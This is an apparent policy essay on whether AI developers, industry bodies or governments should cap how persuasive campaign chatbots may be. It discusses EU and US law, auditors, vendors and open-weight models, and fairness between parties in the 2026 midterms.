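A developer that refuses campaigns on its own loses the business to a rival, but an industry body could solve this problem by setting a shared limit. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could in principle agree on one for all its members. However, it has no power over nonmembers, and competitors who jointly refuse a class of customers risk an antitrust complaint.

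An auditor is well placed to run the test but not to choose the threshold, because whether a one-point change in an election margin is tolerable is a political question that expertise in survey experiments doesn't settle. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for outside evaluators unless the company can find no qualified ones or its model is about as safe as an existing one. A developer could hardly claim that it can't find qualified evaluators, because many university political scientists run survey experiments on persuasion.

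### A company choosing among campaigns

Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By June 2026, two networks of them had spent more than $37 million on the midterms. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) reports that one network has links to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI, and that both were among the biggest outside spenders in congressional races. If these companies also decided which campaigns could use a persuasive chatbot, they would control access for candidates who wanted it but whom their own industry was spending money to defeat.

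Some of those candidates want to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, attacked AI super PAC money while running for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A developer could obstruct such a candidate without openly refusing, by asking for another round of tests or taking weeks to answer an email shortly before the election.

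Careless enforcement can do similar damage without bad intent. *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (EditorDavid, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation in which reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran. ChatGPT wrote several in late July and early August, apparently against OpenAI's rules, but refused the same request around the start of September. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused to write it later that day. With enforcement this inconsistent, two rival campaigns could make the same request and only one would get its email.

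Companies may also favour politicians they fear. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, describes developers defending their models against accusations of bias against conservatives. Bernard recalls that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made politically neutral donations for election administration in 2020, and that Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail. A company that remembers this might find it easier to refuse a challenger than a president's party.

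A developer can reduce these risks by publishing its limit and test before the campaign season, offering every candidate the same version on the same terms, and answering requests within a fixed time. It should give written reasons for a refusal and let an outside panel hear appeals. It could also publish how many requests it approved and refused from each party, though unequal totals wouldn't prove bias if the parties had asked for different things.

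### A government choosing among its opponents

A regulator could order a developer to treat candidates equally and could add up the reach of every company's chatbots, but every government has a stake in the next election.

Suppose a ruling party gets most of the television coverage and its main opponent depends on AI conversations to reach voters. The government could cap persuasive effect at 3 points, saying this would protect democracy. The cap would apply to both parties but barely affect the ruling party. Alternatively, the government could leave a reasonable cap in place and investigate only the opposition's vendor, two weeks before the vote. A democratic government could do either, and a court might not rule until after the election.

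An election commission with members from several parties could set the threshold more safely than a ministry would, although the parties in parliament could still agree on a rule that hurt those outside it.

Government abuse is the harder of the two dangers to escape. A campaign that one developer refuses can try another, but every law-abiding supplier must obey a government ban. The difference shrinks if the few companies with the best models all adopt the same rule, which is another reason to be wary of an industry body that sets a strict limit in private.

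### European law

European law regulates manipulation, political advertising and high-risk AI, but it sets no maximum persuasive effect.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. To be banned, a system must also materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that invents a pension cut to win a vote is plainly deceptive, but it is much less clear whether it causes "significant harm", because the Act's explanatory text stresses harm to health and financial interests, which do not include a person's vote. The ban does not cover an honest chatbot, however persuasive it is.

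The Act's high-risk category fits campaign chatbots better, since it includes systems intended to influence the result of an election or how people vote. The category's rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and will require the provider to manage the system's risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A firm that turns a general-purpose model into a voter chatbot counts as the provider, so these duties apply to the vendor as well as the model's developer. But the provider assesses its own compliance and doesn't need outside approval before releasing the chatbot. The Act doesn't require a persuasion threshold, though a provider could use one to show that it had managed the risk.

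The Act also requires member states to assign supervision of these election systems to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. This partly addresses the fear of a government policing its opponents, because a minister can't simply instruct such an authority.

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice contains the closest thing to a persuasion threshold in European rules. Developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. METR quotes its definition, which covers distorting beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", particularly in long conversations and where people can't tell that they are being influenced. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, judge where their model falls,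 and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable.

The developer writes the tiers, and METR's template shows how hard this is for manipulation. For cyberattacks, the template's proposed tier is a model that can solve half of the challenges that take a human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the template also requires a measurable tier but has only an ellipsis where the tier should be. OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation either. European regulators could press signatories to define these tiers without choosing a number themselves, and could then compare several companies' figures.

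The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label naming who paid for them. Online, advertisers may target people only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, and they may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity. The regulation covers messages spread by any means, so it probably includes a campaign's chatbot. If a voter mentions her trade union and the chatbot chooses its next argument accordingly, regulators will have to decide whether that counts as targeting.

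Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them. AI developers could react the same way to an expensive testing requirement. Campaign chatbots would then be unavailable in Europe even though no parliament had voted to ban them.

### American law

In the United States, a law that capped the persuasiveness of political chatbots would almost certainly be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts let the government restrict political speech based on its content only if the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. A cap on persuasive effect would be hard to defend as narrowly drawn because it would block accurate arguments along with lies.

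The Supreme Court has already rejected the basic idea behind a persuasion threshold, that speech can be restricted because it persuades too well. Vermont had stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor their sales pitches, partly because the pitches worked so well. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down the law, writing that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), it overturned Colorado's ban on paying people to collect petition signatures, because campaigners have a right to choose the means they think most effective. A campaign could make the same argument for using a chatbot. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is itself speech, but the campaign that chooses and instructs the chatbot has its own rights.

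The government also could not defend a cap as a way of helping poor candidates keep up with rich ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others.

Narrower rules have better prospects. States can probably punish people who deliberately mislead voters about when and where to vote. They can also regulate a channel regardless of the message. In 2020 the Supreme Court left a general ban on robocalls to mobile phones in place and struck down only an exception for calls about government debts. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an AI-generated call imitating Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire to skip the 2024 primary. The federal communications regulator then ruled that the existing limits on robocalls apply to AI voices.

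Even laws against deception can fail. More than 30 states limit deepfakes in campaigns, but EditorDavid notes that states often lack the resources to enforce these laws and that some of the laws face constitutional challenges. A federal judge blocked most of California's law in October 2024.

A developer's own limit is different because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. OpenAI can refuse every campaign chatbot without violating anyone's constitutional rights, but a few places, such as Washington, DC, forbid businesses to discriminate by political affiliation. The First Amendment does apply if officials force a limit on a company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A threat to cancel a developer's contracts unless it cut off the other party's chatbot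 would be a clear violation, though the developer might give in quietly rather than sue.

### The new auditors and the division of work

Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. The announced terms do not require the auditors to examine persuasion. Whether they will is still open, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

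Auditors would cover persuasion unevenly if they checked each company against its own rules instead of common ones. An auditor who checked OpenAI against its Preparedness Framework could approve everything without seeing a persuasion score, because the framework no longer tracks persuasion. Google's rules include a manipulation level, so an auditor there could ask how far the latest model was from it. If the White House wants audits to cover persuasion at all six companies, the January standards have to require it. A law that only required companies to measure persuasion and disclose the result would be easier to defend as constitutional than one that capped it, although companies can challenge compulsory disclosure too.

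Splitting the work makes sense. In Europe, an independent authority could approve the limit after public consultation and assign auditors to run the tests. In the United States, the developer has to adopt the limit voluntarily, but it could ask a panel of voters from different parties how large an effect on an election is tolerable, and pay into a common fund for auditors who are assigned at random. The developer could keep the job it does best, which is switching the chatbot on and off.

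### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms showed how much campaigning a threshold would have to cover. The leading example in a CBS News report of 30 October was Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging Representative Riley Moore in heavily Republican West Virginia. His team was using AI chatbots to text voters. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want. He said using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and described them as another way to make voters feel that somebody was listening to them.

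The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and record what voters care about. They try to change minds only in some cases. Anyone enforcing a persuasion threshold would therefore have to distinguish chatbots that canvass opinion from those that shift it, even though the same software can do both in one conversation.

CBS News says the chatbots use the same kind of technology as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but they may not run on any of the three. Voters who get a text can't tell from the conversation which company's model is writing to them, and without knowing that, nobody outside the campaign can tell whose rules apply.

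Nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns that use such chatbots either. NPR reported in July that Convos, the vendor behind the Wisconsin assistant, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100 in 2026. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos sells the chatbot as an improvement on the usual "big block of information followed by a link". Another vendor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts, which is close to the reply rate in Wisconsin. Vendors told NPR that their clients don't like to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react.

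Some firms avoid using chatbots for political campaigning. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which organises and raises funds for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits. A chatbot might give false information, or someone might get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

### Vendors and open-weight models

A campaign may be several contracts away from the company that trained the model it uses. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the product IONCandidate. Subtext supplies the text-messaging system, and aKillion supplies the AI software, which builds a persona from the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messages and answers voters in the candidate's voice. The underlying language model may come from a third company, which might see only a software firm sending it many short messages.

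OpenAI forbids anyone to connect campaign messages to third-party distribution tools, but enforcing its rules is harder than writing them. EditorDavid cites the Washington Post's finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Most may have used it for permitted work such as research, but two stated in public filings that they had used it for advertising, which the rules prohibit. OpenAI could have found both candidates by reading those filings.

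Campaigns can also switch model providers. During the 2024 presidential race, OpenAI suspended chatbots representing the candidates Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Dean Phillips. Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another provider, according to the Social Science Research Council. Campaigns still had an alternative provider in June 2026, since Bernard found that xAI had no clear election policy.

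A developer can't monitor or cut off a vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because there are no logs for the developer to read and no account to suspend. Such a model can still be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues got a small open-weight model to persuade as well as a much larger commercial one. A licence can forbid deceptive uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover them and then sue.

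A gate can still do some good, depending on how campaigns respond. In a hypothetical case, 100 campaigns of equal size use chatbots that each move opinion by 12 points. A gate makes 20 of them stop using chatbots, and the other 80 switch to an ungated model that moves opinion by 9 points. The total effect falls by 40%. If the ungated model is just as persuasive, the total falls by only 20%. If no campaign stops either, the total stays the same and the gate only moves business to the ungated model.

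The results in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* suggest that a campaign that had to switch from Claude to Grok at the end of 2025 would have lost more than a third of its persuasive effect. Newer versions may have closed that gap, so a developer that relies on this argument has to keep checking what its rivals' models can do.

A gate also changes the behaviour of vendors with a reputation to protect. A firm that wants 100 clients can't easily rebuild its product each time a developer cuts it off, and the developer can require it to name its clients, keep logs and pass the same rules on to them. The campaigns that evade the gate will tend to be those that care least about the rules. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent deception, but it matters less for keeping ordinary campaigns out of an arms race.

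Refusing a campaign can also do harm, because the campaign may switch to a model that makes more false claims and whose operators monitor it less. This is a good argument for offering honest campaigns a supervised chatbot with a conversation limit, so that fewer of them have a reason to switch.

### Fairness between campaigns

Even an honestly enforced threshold can favour one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as persuasive when it argued for the liberal side, so a limit of 15 points, applied to each chatbot separately, would have banned a liberal group's chatbot and allowed a conservative group's. The developer should instead apply the higher score to both sides. A conservative group would then lose a chatbot that had passed its own test, but that is better than banning only one side's chatbot.

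A complete ban isn't neutral in practice either, because Republicans have adopted AI faster. Axios reported in April that 49% of Democratic consultants used it every day, and that a larger share of Republican consultants did. A ban would currently restrict Republicans more, and developers already under attack for bias would have to defend it.

Models should be tested separately in each country because their effect on voters can differ. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a limit of 5 points on the change in stated votes would have allowed the chatbots in the United States and blocked them in Canada and Poland. Testing is harder in small countries, because a test needs as many participants in Estonia as in the United States and Estonia has far fewer people to recruit. Until a developer has results for a country, it could assume that the model's effect there equals the highest it has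 measured anywhere.

Challengers have the most to gain from campaign chatbots, but they could be the first to fail if each campaign had to test its own. Voters know little about a new candidate, so a conversation full of facts may change their views a lot, while the same kind of conversation about a senator of 20 years may hardly change them. The incumbent's chatbot could therefore pass and the challenger's fail, even if both ran on the same model. The developer can avoid this by testing one standard chatbot on a fixed set of issues and candidates and applying the result to every campaign.

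Campaigns need more money to reach voters than to use the software. The Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer in the Washington Post's analysis, at roughly $9,700. Many small campaigns could afford that, but not phone lists and millions of texts. An equal limit on conversations for each side would help poorer candidates, and a developer may impose one even though *Buckley* would probably stop the government from doing so. But the developer can't give poor candidates the chatbot for free, because federal law forbids companies to supply candidates with services below the usual price.

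Super PACs complicate the limit. Consultants expect campaigns to leave more of their AI-generated material to these groups, as they already do with negative advertising. If the developer gives each side one allowance of conversations, a super PAC could use it up by September, and the candidate it supports is not legally allowed to coordinate with it to prevent this. An opponent's allies could even set up a sham group to waste the allowance. If each super PAC gets its own allowance, a rich candidate's supporters can get more conversations by creating more super PACs. The least bad solution is probably to reserve most of each side's conversations for the candidate and make the outside groups share the rest.
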